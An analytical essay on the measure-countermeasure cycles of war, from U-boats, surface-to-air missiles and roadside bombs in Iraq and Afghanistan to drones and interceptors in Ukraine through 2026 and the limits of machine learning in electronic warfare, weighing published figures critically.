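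Neither side eliminated the other's weapon. The jamming pods took up space for bombs or fuel, added drag and forced pilots to fly in fixed formations, so the missiles hampered American aircraft even when they missed. The Americans could bomb the launch sites but not the factories that made the missiles, which were in the Soviet Union.

Egyptian and Syrian missiles and guns inflicted heavy losses on the Israeli air force in 1973, but in 1982 the Israelis won what Werrell, in *Archie to SAM*, calls "a striking victory" over Syrian aircraft and missiles. Werrell credits the coordinated use of all arms, including drones, electronic-warfare aircraft and missiles that home in on radars.

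### Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan

Insurgents in Iraq set off most of their roadside bombs (improvised explosive devices, or IEDs) by radio in 2004 and 2005. Their transmitters ranged from garage-door openers to sophisticated radios, Lieutenant General Thomas Metz recalls in the U.S. Army's *Joint IED Defeat Organization Steps Up Fight*. Metz headed that organization, which the Pentagon set up in 2006 to defeat these bombs. After the United States had spent billions on jammers, he says, the bombers went back to command wires and pressure plates, which use no radio. A command wire leads back to the bomber, so the change probably made some attacks riskier to carry out, but it cost little money.

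*Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018) describes similar exchanges in Afghanistan. Soldiers pushed a heavy roller in front of a vehicle to set off pressure plates early. Insurgents then moved the explosive back from the plate, so that it went off under the vehicle when the roller pressed the plate. When troops received metal detectors in large numbers, insurgents built bombs with little or no metal.

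#### Casualties per bomb and the number of bombs

According to the U.S. Army's *Organization Makes Progress Defeating IEDs*, JIEDDO's first director, Montgomery Meigs, said that insurgents in Iraq had to plant four to five times as many bombs to cause one casualty as they had three and a half years earlier. The defences were working very well by that measure, but Meigs said the number of Americans killed and wounded had stayed about the same because insurgents were planting so many more bombs.

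Casualties later fell, mainly because there were fewer bombs. Metz, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JIEDDO Winning “Strategic” IED Fight*, gives figures of about 2,800 bomb incidents a month in late 2006 and about 500 two years later. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2011), which names no source for its numbers, gives about five bombs per coalition casualty in 2006 and nine in 2008.

| Iraq | Bombs per casualty | Number of bombs | Casualties |
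|---|---|---|---|
| The three and a half years Meigs describes | Up four- to fivefold | Up by about as much | About the same |
| Late 2006 to late 2008 | From 5 to 9 | From 2,800 to 500 a month | From about 560 to about 55 a month |

The casualty figures in the bottom row are a rough calculation from two sources that may count bombs differently. They imply a tenfold drop. The smaller number of bombs explains a factor of between five and six, and the lower success rate explains a factor of less than two.

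Figures from 2007, the year of the US troop surge in Iraq, support this. Miles, in a military news report, gives 3,239 bomb incidents for March, of which 1,641 were explosions, and 1,560 for October, of which 763 were explosions. Incidents halved, but the share that exploded fell only from 51 to 49 per cent, so soldiers had become hardly any better at finding bombs before they went off. The general who presented the figures credited the fall in incidents partly to the extra troops, and *Improvised Bombs* (2008), an article about a JIEDDO report, gives military operations the largest role. It adds that JIEDDO had cancelled two devices for setting off bombs at a distance because they interfered with the jammers.

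By 2010 the threat to American soldiers in Iraq was small. Bombs killed eight of them in the first nine months of that year, compared with 40 in the same period of 2009, according to CSIS's *Afghan and Iraqi Metrics and the IED Threat* (2010). Most of the soldiers who might have been hit were also leaving, since American combat troops withdrew that August. CSIS cautions that the trend for Iraqis may have been very different.

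#### No improvement in Afghanistan

Trebbi and colleagues analysed military records of 94,679 bomb incidents in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2014. The bomb exploded in about 39 per cent of them, and in the rest soldiers found the bomb or its parts first. The share that exploded did not fall over the nine years, and neither did the share of explosions that killed or wounded coalition soldiers. Meanwhile, the United States was spending about $4 billion a year on research into defences, and another $50 billion on bomb-resistant vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan.

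A flat line could mean that the equipment was useless or that insurgents kept pace with it. Trebbi and colleagues think the second explanation is much more likely, but they could not obtain data on where troops used which equipment, so they infer it from cases like the roller. They also roughly estimate what would have happened without the spending. The Afghan police received few new defences, and explosions became more likely to hurt them. If coalition soldiers had followed the same trend, about 849 more attacks would have caused casualties. The total cost was at least $80 billion, or roughly $94 million for each such attack prevented. Trebbi and colleagues call these figures conjectures. A later version of their paper, published in 2020, includes a formal model of insurgent learning.

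### A progress curve for fatal attacks

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) claimed in *Science* that the time between fatal attacks follows a simple pattern, which planners could use to estimate how fast attacks will escalate. Their preprint, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011), gives the mathematics for Afghanistan and Iraq. JIEDDO supported the research.

A fatal day is a day on which hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province. The curve is

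τn = τ1 · n^(−b).

Here τ1 is the number of days between the first two fatal days in the province, and τn is the nth such interval. The exponent b measures escalation. The intervals shrink if b is positive, stay the same if it is zero, and grow if it is negative. Manufacturers use the same kind of curve to describe how a task gets quicker with practice.

Johnson and colleagues took deaths from the public database iCasualties, from 2001 to summer 2010 for Afghanistan and from 2003 to summer 2010 for Iraq, and fitted a curve to each province with enough fatal days. They then compared the Afghan provinces and found that b rises with the first interval, along the line

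b = 0.91 × log₁₀ τ1 − 1.25.

The line accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in b between provinces (R² = 0.9). In a province where the first interval was 100 days, b would be 0.57, so the 10th interval would be about 27 days and the 100th about 7.

The paper explains the pattern as a race between the insurgents, whom it calls the Red Queen, and the army, the Blue King. After each fatal day, the insurgents' lead grows or shrinks by one step, as if by coin toss, and a larger lead means more frequent attacks. After n fatal days the typical lead is proportional to the square root of n, which gives a b of 0.5. If the army never adapted, the lead would grow at every step and b would be 1. If the army answered every advance at once, b would be close to 0. The measured values scatter around 0.5. In Iraq the intervals between fatal days began to lengthen around the time of the surge, so b turned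 negative.

Political scientists objected to the study's data and methods. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (The Monkey Cage, 2011) points out that the study used 440 fatal bomb attacks in Afghanistan, where insurgents had planted at least 21,000 bombs, and about 1,200 of some 86,000 in Iraq. Johnson and colleagues left out non-fatal attacks because they happened almost daily and so produced no useful intervals. But whether an attack kills depends on armour and patrol routes as well as on the bomber's skill. The article also objects that the model leaves out civilians, whose support both sides were fighting over, and that the study never properly tests rival explanations.

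Clauset and Gleditsch offer one such rival explanation in a revised version of *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009). They argue that attacks speed up because the group grows, which would explain the trend without a race. Growth would count as recovery by replacement, and building better bombs as recovery by change, but the intervals between deaths do not show which occurred.

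Chance differences in the first interval may also explain the line between b and τ1 more simply. If the line held exactly, every province would reach an interval of about 24 days at around its 13th fatal day, however quiet or violent it had been at the start. Provinces with similar levels of violence would show much the same pattern if some happened to begin with an unusually long or short interval. The curve describes escalation in these two wars reasonably well, but it is weak evidence that adaptation caused the escalation.

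### What the winning defenders had in common

The Allies in 1943, the coalition in Iraq and the Israelis in 1982 all used several measures together. In the Bay of Biscay, the usual way for a U-boat to escape the night aircraft exposed it to the day patrols. In Afghanistan, by contrast, bomb-makers could escape the jammers at almost no cost by replacing radio triggers with pressure plates, and they also had a cheap way to defeat the rollers that troops used against the plates.

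The winners also had enough forces to exploit a temporary advantage. In 1942, by contrast, the Leigh Light forced U-boats to surface by day, but the daytime patrols were too weak to do lasting damage before the U-boats got radar warning receivers.

In at least two of the three cases, the defender made attacks less successful and also reduced the opponent's ability to continue them. Germany ran short of experienced submarine crews. In Iraq, operations against the bombers' networks probably contributed to the fall in the number of bombs, and JIEDDO's report for 2008 states that the enemy kept adapting "except when disrupted" by such operations. In the contests that the defender lost or that remained undecided, the defender could not reach the source of the opponent's weapons or fighters. North Vietnam received new missiles from abroad, and nearly all of the Taliban's full-time fighters spent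 the winter in Pakistan's border regions and returned in spring.

Responding quickly to each new adaptation seems to matter less once the opponent has been weakened in this way. The British replacement radar came about four months late, but by then Germany could no longer take advantage of the delay.

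## The drone war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is still going on, so nobody yet knows how its contests between drones and counter-measures will end, and most of the figures come from one army or the other. But the adaptation is easier to follow than in earlier wars. Both sides attack with drones and defend against them, and each quickly copies what works for the other.

The drone war in Ukraine consists of two largely separate contests. Near the front, small drones attack soldiers and vehicles over a few tens of kilometres. Behind the front, Russia sends long-range one-way drones of the Shahed family against cities and power stations. Meduza notes that the two types of drone have almost nothing in common, and many of the defences differ too.

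### Short-range attack drones

Drones cause most casualties at the front. *Ukraine's Drone War*, a report by Kasapoğlu for the Hudson Institute, an American think-tank, cites estimates that they caused 70 to 80 per cent of deaths and injuries on both sides in 2025. Drones accounted for about 40 per cent of damaged vehicles in 2024 and a reported 60 to 70 per cent by early 2025. For much of that time, units like Shutyi's were fitting more jammers to their vehicles.

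These figures measure drones' share of the damage, not their hit rate. An army can raise that share by flying more drones, even if a smaller fraction arrives. Ukraine made an estimated four million drones and other robotic systems in 2025 and is on course for five to six million in 2026, according to Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. If jamming stops 70 to 95 per cent of radio-controlled drones, as the Ukrainian officer estimated, roughly 5 to 30 per cent would escape the jammers, and some of those would then miss. Skill matters too. Meduza reports that large specialised drone units use fewer drones per target destroyed than small teams inside infantry brigades do.

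#### Radio control and wider jamming

An FPV drone needs two radio links, one to carry the pilot's commands to the drone and one to carry the camera picture back. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen describes a January 2026 visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop where engineers had made the command link highly resistant to Russian jamming, partly by letting the drone change channels automatically. The video link remained vulnerable. Russian jammers fill the pilot's screen with static, so the drone still responds to commands but the pilot cannot see where it is going.

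Digital video resists jamming better than analogue, but it costs more and the picture reaches the pilot later. A delay of 100 milliseconds instead of 20 can make an attack fail, so most FPV drones at the front still used analogue video. Changing frequencies restored control at little cost until the jammers covered the new band.

Wider jamming has drawbacks for the defender. Russia responds to new drone frequencies by flooding broad bands along much of the front with high-power signals, which Schwennesen says takes an enormous logistical effort. The jammers also disrupt friendly drones, so an army that jams every frequency interferes with its own attacks.

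#### Fibre-optic control

Russia first used fibre-optic drones at scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) explains that the drones did so much damage there because the Ukrainians depended on a single supply route, from Sumy to Sudzha, which the drones could watch and attack regardless of jamming. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles in Kursk than Russia did, and withdrew in March 2025.

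Sutea bases part of this account on strike videos published by Russian war bloggers, who choose what to show. A force with one supply road would also have been vulnerable to other weapons. But the videos suggest that Russia concentrated its new drones where they would do the most harm, since a disproportionate share of the attacks up to September 2025 took place in that small sector.

The cable restored what jamming had taken away, including a clear picture up to the moment of impact. It also made the drones harder to detect, because they transmit nothing. But the drone has to carry the cable. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) quotes the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov as saying that the cable would reduce both the warhead and the range of the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone that began to appear with fibre in September 2025. Cables can also snag on the ground,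 and ISW describes a Russian design that adjusts the cable's tension to prevent this.

Supply also limited the switch to fibre-optic drones. In September 2025, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv observed that the Russians opposite still relied largely on radio-controlled drones because they lacked trained fibre-optic operators. Jammers could therefore still stop many of the drones in that sector a year after Kursk.

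Ukraine copied fibre-optic drones before it found a good defence against them. By mid-2025 its production was growing fast, and within months the authorities had approved more than 80 Ukrainian designs. One Ukrainian drone unit now has a model with a range of about 40 kilometres. In February 2026, Sutea listed defences ranging from shotguns as a last resort to acoustic sensors and experimental detection software, but none of them works reliably. The drones have also spread beyond Ukraine. According to Meduza, Iran's allies used almost nothing but fibre-optic drones against Israeli forces in Lebanon.

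#### Machine vision, nets and fog

Machine-vision guidance, the other answer to jamming, helps only in the last part of the flight. The pilot still needs a link to the drone to find the target, and the software needs a clear view of the target. The Yolka, a Russian interceptor drone with machine vision, reportedly becomes less effective when its crew launches it towards the sun.

Nets work against all three kinds of guidance because they stop the drone itself. Horowitz and colleagues report that Ukraine hangs them along important supply roads. Nets protect only the stretch they cover, and troops elsewhere have to avoid being seen, so Ukrainian units increasingly move at night, in bad weather or under trees.

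Russia used the weather on a larger scale in the autumn of 2025. At the time, most Ukrainian drones carried ordinary daylight cameras, which work poorly in fog. David Axe, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, writes that Russian vehicles began to advance under fog in October and broke into Pokrovsk in early November. Ukrainian units then switched many drones to thermal cameras. Russian gains peaked at about 70 square kilometres a day at the start of December and fell to about 10 by the end of the year.

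Axe attributes the fall to the new cameras. He gives no hit rates from before and after the change, and Russia was also losing a great many soldiers that month, so the cameras may explain only part of the fall. The case still shows that a defence can fail even if the weapon it faces doesn't change, since the Russians had kept the same vehicles and waited for conditions in which the drones could not find them.

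#### Hunting the scouts and the pilots

Cheap attack drones have crude cameras and little flying time, so they usually depend on more expensive reconnaissance drones to find targets. Meduza calls shooting down these reconnaissance drones the best defence against attack drones of all kinds. It works whether the attack drone is controlled by radio, cable or software.

Many Ukrainian brigades now have interceptor drones to use against Russian scout drones. Mick Ryan, in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think-tank, reports that Russia responded very quickly. Its units studied videos that Ukrainians had posted on social media, then flew their scouts higher, painted them to make them harder to spot, and made them able to dodge. According to ISW, this ability to dodge developed over about a year. Ukrainian troops noticed the first radio detectors on Russian scouts in autumn 2024,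 and extra cameras to spot interceptors appeared in March 2025. By September, most of Russia's Supercam scouts carried a receiver that made the drone evade automatically and jammed the interceptor's video.

Both armies also hunt each other's drone pilots. Kasapoğlu describes how, by mid-2025, Russia was using drones to locate Ukrainian pilots, jammers and radars, then attacking them with artillery, glide bombs and fibre-optic drones. A trained pilot takes longer to replace than a drone, and changing how the drones are guided doesn't help a crew that has lost its pilot. Even so, neither army can clear the other's drone operators from a wide area, because small drones cannot destroy the fortifications and basements where they shelter.

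Together these changes have made movement near the front extremely dangerous. Kasapoğlu estimates that no-man's-land extends roughly ten kilometres on either side of the line. Russia often attacks with groups of two to five men on foot, which preserves its vehicles but limits how far it can advance after a breakthrough. Forces defending against drones have adapted by giving up much of what armies used to do, and counting the drones they stop would not measure that loss.

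### Shaheds against guns, missiles and jamming

Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities with Iranian Shahed drones in autumn 2022 and later built its own version, the Geran. *Russian Drone Warfare* (Black, 2025) gives a reported cost of $200,000 for each imported drone and cites one estimate of $35,000 for the Russian-made Geran-2. Producing the drones in Russia also made them easier to modify. UNN's *Number of Russian kamikaze drone launches against Ukraine quadrupled this year* (2025) reports that Russian factories added versions with a 90-kilogram warhead, compared with about 50 kilograms in the original.

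Ukraine's cheapest defence was the mobile fire team, a crew with a machine gun on a vehicle. To warn these teams, Ukrainians strapped networked mobile phones to poles and trees to listen for drones, and later replaced the phones with purpose-built sensors. Russia then flew its drones higher, out of range of the guns. This made them easier to detect by radar, but detection only helps if the defender has a weapon that can reach the drone.

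Missiles can reach a Geran strike drone, but they are scarce. Russia exploits this by mixing in Gerberas, cheap drones that look like Gerans and often serve as decoys. In December 2025 Russia launched 5,131 drones, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the other 40 per cent were decoys (Anokhin, 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*). A defender who cannot tell them apart has to fire at both.

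Russia responded to the jamming of satellite navigation with larger antennas. It also added cameras and radio control to some Shaheds, probably from June 2025, so that an operator could pursue a moving target. A video from 1 October 2025 reportedly showed one hitting a moving locomotive. The radio link restricted these drones to a range of about 200 kilometres, and Beskrestnov considered their use limited at the time.

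Russia also tried to attack the aircraft defending against its drones. Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* reports that Russia adapted Geran-2 drones to carry portable anti-aircraft missiles and attack aircraft sent to intercept them.

### Interceptor drones and the jet-powered answer

In early 2026 Ukraine began using interceptor drones in large numbers. They had already proved effective in 2025, and they were both cheap and able to reach the attacking drones. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones*, an analysis for the Ukrainian outlet Texty, that interceptors flew nearly 55 per cent more sorties in March than in February. An interceptor is probably less likely to hit than an anti-aircraft missile, but its low price makes up for this. Its main drawbacks are its short range and the large number of trained crews needed to cover a country.

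Estimates of what the interceptors achieved differ widely. Harasym and colleagues estimate that they had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types by May. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*, Censor.NET's summary of their work, gives this figure as the total for May alone. If that is right, interceptors accounted for at most about half of the long-range drones that Ukraine stopped that month.

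Some reports say interceptors destroyed 33,000 drones in March 2026, but the figure has no clear official source. Most of these drones cannot have been Shaheds, because Russia launched only about 36,400 long-range drones and decoys in the first half of the year. The figure might be right if most were small drones at the front.

Russia tried to overwhelm the defence in May. On 13 and 14 May it launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles, its largest attack to date, killing 24 people in Kyiv, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia*. Launches then fell. Harasym and colleagues conclude that the interceptors had gained the advantage, though Russian factories may also have been switching to a new model.

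That model had a jet engine. Jet-powered drones can reach 600 kilometres an hour, more than three times the speed of an ordinary Shahed (Basmat, 2026, *800 Russian jet-powered drones launched over 4 days*). Most interceptors could not catch them. Russia launched around 350 in June, 1,500 in July and, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*, about 2,800 in August. The August figure would be more than half of all the long-range drones launched that month.

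Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to foresee this. Black had already reported in November 2025 that Russia was starting to produce a jet-powered Geran. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia's ballistic missile and jet-propelled drone blitz keeps Kyiv on edge* (2026) reported that at the end of September 2026 the drones were still flying too fast and too high for Ukraine's ground-based defences. Some combat units were testing faster interceptors, but producing and fielding them takes months.

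Ukraine filled the gap with fighter aircraft. *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* (Myronyshena, 2026) lists F-16s, Mirages and MiG-29s among the aircraft that played a significant role in October. President Zelensky said that F-16s were shooting down up to 60 per cent of the jet drones (LB.ua, 2026, *У жовтні ППО знищила понад 4800 російських "шахедів"* ["In October, air defence destroyed more than 4,800 Russian Shaheds"]).

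The General Staff claimed to have stopped 66 per cent of the jet drones and 89 per cent of the ordinary Shaheds in October. In the week of 22 to 28 November, the figure for jet drones reached 77.4 per cent. Meanwhile, Ukraine had ordered more than 1,000 new interceptors, and 22 teams were working on fast models, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (2026).

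### How long the cycles take

Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American research organisation CNA, estimated in summer 2025 that both sides developed new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko said a cycle usually took a few months but occasionally a few weeks, and gave a change of radio frequency as an example of a short one. Both estimates appear in Axe's article and are expert judgements rather than averages of recorded cases.

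The better documented changes in this war took longer, on the whole.

| Change | In large numbers from | Answer | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian vehicles move in fog | October 2025 | Thermal cameras, by December 2025 | 2 months |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | March 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds, June 2026 | 3 months |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | June 2026 | Fighter aircraft in a larger role, October 2026 | 4 months, partial answer |
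| Russian fibre-optic drones | August 2024 | Ukrainian fibre-optic drones, mid-2025 | 10 months, a copy and not a defence |

These four cases suggest that a change of software or settings can take weeks, while a new airframe or engine takes months. Four cases are too few for a reliable average, and journalists are more likely to write about large changes than about a new frequency. The delay before the jet drones also looks shorter than it was, because Russia had been preparing them since 2025 and only had to increase production when interceptors became a problem.

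If Russia needs three months to counter a defence and Ukraine needs four to adapt in turn, then by the cycle-time formula Ukraine has a fully working defence for three months in every seven. This understates Ukraine's protection, because most of the old defence kept working against ordinary Shaheds throughout.

### How many drones get through

Kasapoğlu reports that Russia launched more than 8,000 long-range drones and decoys in May 2026, about twice as many as in May 2025. A defence that stops 90 per cent of drones lets through 400 out of 4,000, but 800 out of 8,000. To keep the number at 400, it would have to stop 95 per cent of the 8,000.

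The most complete series for 2026 comes from *Россия пытается продавить Киев катализацией террора* ("Russia is trying to break Kyiv by stepping up terror", 2026), by the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA and the group Information Resistance. The table compares it with 2025 figures from other analysts. The June and July figures are calculated from daily averages in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. The August figure comes from Welsch (2025), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol VIII*, and the October figure from Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X*. The September figure is calculated from the percentage change given in Vol. X.

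| Month | Launched in 2025 | Launched in 2026 | Share stopped in 2026 | Not stopped in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | About 4,000 | 8,150 | 94% | 508 |
| June | About 5,400 | 5,749 | 92% | 460 |
| July | About 6,300 | 4,515 | 90% | 442 |
| August | 4,207 | 5,004 | 86% | 697 |
| September | About 5,600 | 6,438 | 87% | 863 |
| October | 5,298 | 6,076 | 87% | 782 |
| November | – | 5,990 | 87% | 808 |

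Russia launched about a quarter fewer drones in November 2026 than in May, but 59 per cent more got through. The share stopped fell from 94 to 87 per cent, so the share getting through more than doubled, from about 6 to 13 per cent.

In the week of 22 to 28 November, jet drones made up more than three quarters of the Russian drones that got through Ukraine's defences. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives the General Staff's figures. Russia launched 1,126 jet drones that week, nearly 60 per cent of the total, and 255 of them got through. Ukraine stopped 91 per cent of the other drones, so about 70 of those got through.

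#### Why the published rates disagree

Interception rates depend on what the defender counts as an interception. Between August and October 2024, Ukraine shot down 71 per cent of 4,300 drones, according to Goncharova (2024), in *Russia launches record number of drones in October, General Staff reports*. Another 24 per cent were "locally lost", meaning they vanished from radar, presumably because of jamming or other faults. The General Staff said only 5 per cent reached their targets. The interception rate for those three months is therefore 71 per cent, or 95 per cent if the lost drones are included.

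The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think-tank, counted more than 44,000 launches in the first ten months of 2025 and found that Ukraine had destroyed about 64 per cent, as UNN reports. Much of the difference between that figure and the 94 per cent for May 2026 may come from whether the count includes drones that were jammed or lost, rather than from an improvement in Ukraine's defences.

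Even figures for the same month can conflict. For October 2026, OBOZ.UA reports that 782 of 6,076 drones got through, or about 13%. The General Staff's own total is 4,859 stopped out of 6,473, which leaves 1,614 not stopped, or about 25%. The General Staff counts only Shahed-type drones, so decoys may account for part of the gap between the rates, but they do not explain why the General Staff counts more launches. The trend within one series is safer evidence than the level in any series, though outsiders cannot check either the trend or the level from the published totals.

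Russia publishes even less than Ukraine. Its defence ministry claimed to have shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones on the night of 16 November 2026, but didn't say how many it missed. In Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026), Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute gives a rule of thumb that about 10 per cent of drones get through, which would mean roughly 150 that night. Like Ukraine, Russia lets some drones through even when it shoots most of them down, and it has a much larger territory to defend.

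### What it costs to stop a drone

Kasapoğlu puts the price of a Shahed at $20,000 to $30,000. An IRIS-T, a European anti-aircraft missile, costs about $450,000, and the most advanced Patriot missile around $3.7 million. At $25,000 each, 8,000 Shaheds would cost $200 million. Shooting down 90 per cent of them with one IRIS-T each would cost $3.2 billion, sixteen times as much. Ukraine could not get that many missiles at any price.

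Cheaper weapons change this calculation. Meduza describes an American kit that turns an unguided rocket into a laser-guided one for less than $30,000. The United States has supplied it for Ukraine's F-16s. At one rocket per drone, the same 7,200 interceptions would cost no more than $216 million, about as much as the attack, not counting the cost of flying the aircraft.

Interceptor drones can be cheaper still. Ryan reports that the interceptors used at the front cost much less than the Russian drones they bring down. It is more useful to compare the cost per kill, which is the interceptor's price divided by its chance of a hit. If an interceptor costs a tenth as much as its target and hits one time in four, each kill costs 40 per cent of the target's price, not counting the crew and the radar.

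In October 34 per cent of jet drones got through, compared with 11 per cent of ordinary Shaheds. A jet drone was about three times as likely to arrive, so if both types do equal damage, it was worth buying at less than three times the price. By late November it was only about 2.5 times as likely to arrive, although the figure for the slower drones then included decoys. Better defences against jet drones reduce what Russia gains from the more expensive engine, even when many of the drones still get through.

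Jamming still raises the attacker's costs too. According to Meduza, the need to get round it makes drones much more expensive to produce.

### Has adaptation beaten the defences?

On one reading, Russia has defeated each defence in turn. Its drones got round jammers by using fibre-optic cable, machine guns by flying higher, and interceptors by flying faster. The effects are visible over Kyiv, where monitoring channels recorded more than 630 drones between 1 August and 20 October 2026, twice as many as in the same period of 2025. On average, each drone also flew nearly twice as far over the city before it crashed, hit something or left. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion*, from July 2026, finds that the reported damage from Russian strikes has also increased.

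The other reading is that the defences have limited the damage. Monthly reports from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), a German political foundation, support this for the period before the jets arrived. In February the foundation observed that Russia was launching fewer very large waves than in autumn 2025, presumably because they had not been more successful. Fewer drones got through in June than in May, continuing a decline that had begun the previous autumn. After the jets arrived, more drones got through, but Ukraine still stopped most drones of every type.

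The June report also shows that leakage is an imperfect measure of damage. Fewer drones got through (571, down from 634), but they hit more objects (485, up from 458), according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Damage also depends on missiles. In October 2025 Russia launched fewer drones than the month before but more missiles, and caused the most extensive destruction of the year up to then. By November, Ukraine had lost around 70 per cent of its electricity generating capacity since 2022, the UK Defence Journal reports. Even the drones that Ukraine shot down probably contributed to this, by using up air-defence missiles that it needed for other targets.

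The evidence fits the first reading for individual defences and the second for the defence as a whole. No single measure kept its original effect for long, but few became useless, and together they still stopped about seven of every eight drones in November 2026. The combined defence has kept Ukraine's cities functioning but has not protected the power supply, so whether the damage counts as bounded depends on the standard used.

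The pace of change may also have slowed. According to OBOZ.UA, its analysts could identify a new modification of Russia's attack drones every three or four days in the summer of 2026, but only a few in all of November. Russia may have been running out of easy changes, or it may have settled on the jet engine and focused on production. At November's launch rate, Ukraine would have to stop 91.5 per cent of drones to bring the number getting through back to its May level.

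## Machines that learn from the defence

People worked out nearly all the changes described so far. Software can take over part of that work, but it shortens the adaptation cycle only by the time people used to spend on that part.

Suppose an attacker takes two weeks to find an answer to a counter-measure and four weeks to build and deliver it. Software that finds the answer instantly cuts this six-week cycle to four weeks. If the defender needs 12 weeks to reply, the average effectiveness of a 90 per cent counter-measure falls from 30 to 22.5 per cent. If the answer is software, such as new settings for a radio the drone already carries, the attacker has nothing to build. If those settings reach the drones within a day, the average drops to about 1 per cent.

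### What a learning machine has to do

A machine that learns from a defence can go wrong at any step. It has to detect the counter-measure and assess whether its own action worked. If the action failed, it has to choose another, share the result with other machines, and check that the change has done no harm.

Detecting a counter-measure is difficult because other problems can look the same. A drone may lose its radio link because of jamming, a hill or a loose antenna. Some counter-measures leave no trace, like the cardboard boxes that hid US Marines from an AI surveillance system.

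It is hardest to judge whether an action worked when the machine is destroyed. A one-way drone stops transmitting whether it hits its target or a gunner shoots it down. Suppose that, of 100 attacking drones, 40 hit the target, 30 crash close to it and 30 crash farther away. If the software counts every drone that stopped transmitting close to the target as a hit, it records a success rate of 70 per cent. If the defender later stops 20 of the 40 drones that would have hit, just before impact, the true rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent, but the software still records 70. The attacker needs another source of information to notice the change, such as a second drone that films the target.

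Reusable scout drones cause a different problem, because only the drones that survive bring back recordings. These recordings show defences that failed to stop a drone, so a model trained on them will underestimate the best defences.

Even with accurate reports, a small improvement takes many flights to detect. If a new tactic raises the hit rate from 10 to 20 per cent, the attacker needs about 200 flights with each tactic for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the rate rises from 10 to 80 per cent, about ten flights with each are enough. Russia launches about 6,000 long-range drones a month, so it could compare two tactics over 200 flights each in two days, if it learns the results and the defence stays the same.

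Hardware limits which new actions a machine can choose. Software can switch a radio to any frequency its chip supports, but it cannot add a fibre-optic cable. Trying unfamiliar options also means losing drones that might have done better with a known one.

Drones need a communications link to share what they learn, which jamming may block and which can reveal the sender's position. Sharing also gives every drone the same blind spots, which makes the force easier to defeat than a varied one.

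The last step is to test the updated model. A model that has learned to recognise new camouflage may become worse at recognising the old kind, or may mistake more civilian vehicles for targets. Technicians can check for these problems only with suitable images, and images collected a month earlier will not include the latest decoys.

### Electronic warfare in flight

Military aircraft already respond to radio threats automatically, but they usually choose from a list of responses that people wrote beforehand. A receiver measures features of an incoming signal, such as its frequency and pulse rate, and looks for a match in a threat library. If it finds one, the aircraft uses the response stored with that entry, which might be a warning to the pilot or a particular type of jamming.

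The US Air Force's electronic warfare integrated reprogramming enterprise examines intelligence on an opponent's radars and jammers, then configures aircraft software and hardware to respond, according to the RAND study *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023).

A library works best for signals that analysts have already seen. North Vietnam's missile crews took away American pilots' launch warning just by changing how they used their radar. A modern radar can change its signal through software. Vedula and colleagues conclude that the Air Force needs much faster updates than its existing process can provide. Against the most advanced threats, an aircraft would have to assess the signals around it, detect the threat and work out a response within seconds to minutes.

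Cognitive electronic warfare attempts to do this with machine learning on the aircraft itself. The software might try one type of jamming against an unfamiliar radar, then switch to another if the radar keeps tracking. It can infer whether the jamming worked from what the radar does next, because effective jamming should make the radar lose its target and start searching again. But a crew with optical sights, like those the North Vietnamese used from 1968, can turn the radar off and still fire. If the software treats the radar shutting down as success, it will repeat a response that did not protect the aircraft.

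Vedula and colleagues, who based their conclusions on four case studies of the technologies involved, treat cognitive electronic warfare as something the Air Force has yet to achieve. They also recommend the smaller step of sending new library files to aircraft in the war zone, including during flight. This would make the library faster to update without leaving the response to a learning algorithm, but it would require different software, more computing power on board and changes in policy.

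#### The Green Wolf flight test

In July 2026 the American companies L3Harris and Shield AI announced a flight test that automated some of these steps (L3Harris, 2026). L3Harris had fitted its Green Wolf, a small uncrewed aircraft for electronic warfare, with Hivemind, Shield AI's software for flying missions without a pilot. Drones in the test detected and analysed unknown radio emitters and shared the data over the DiSCO network. Hivemind then routed follow-on aircraft through a safe zone without human input.

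The network is meant to combine what several aircraft pick up. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, gives the example of one drone detecting a signal, a second finding its direction and a third confirming its location.

The aircraft used new information, but nothing in the announcement suggests that the software learned. If Hivemind had learned, it would handle a similar emitter better on a later flight because of what happened on this one. A car's navigation system also sends drivers around an accident, but doing so does not make it better at planning routes. The test covered sensing, choosing and sharing, and L3Harris does not report that the software judged how well the new route had worked or changed itself as a result.

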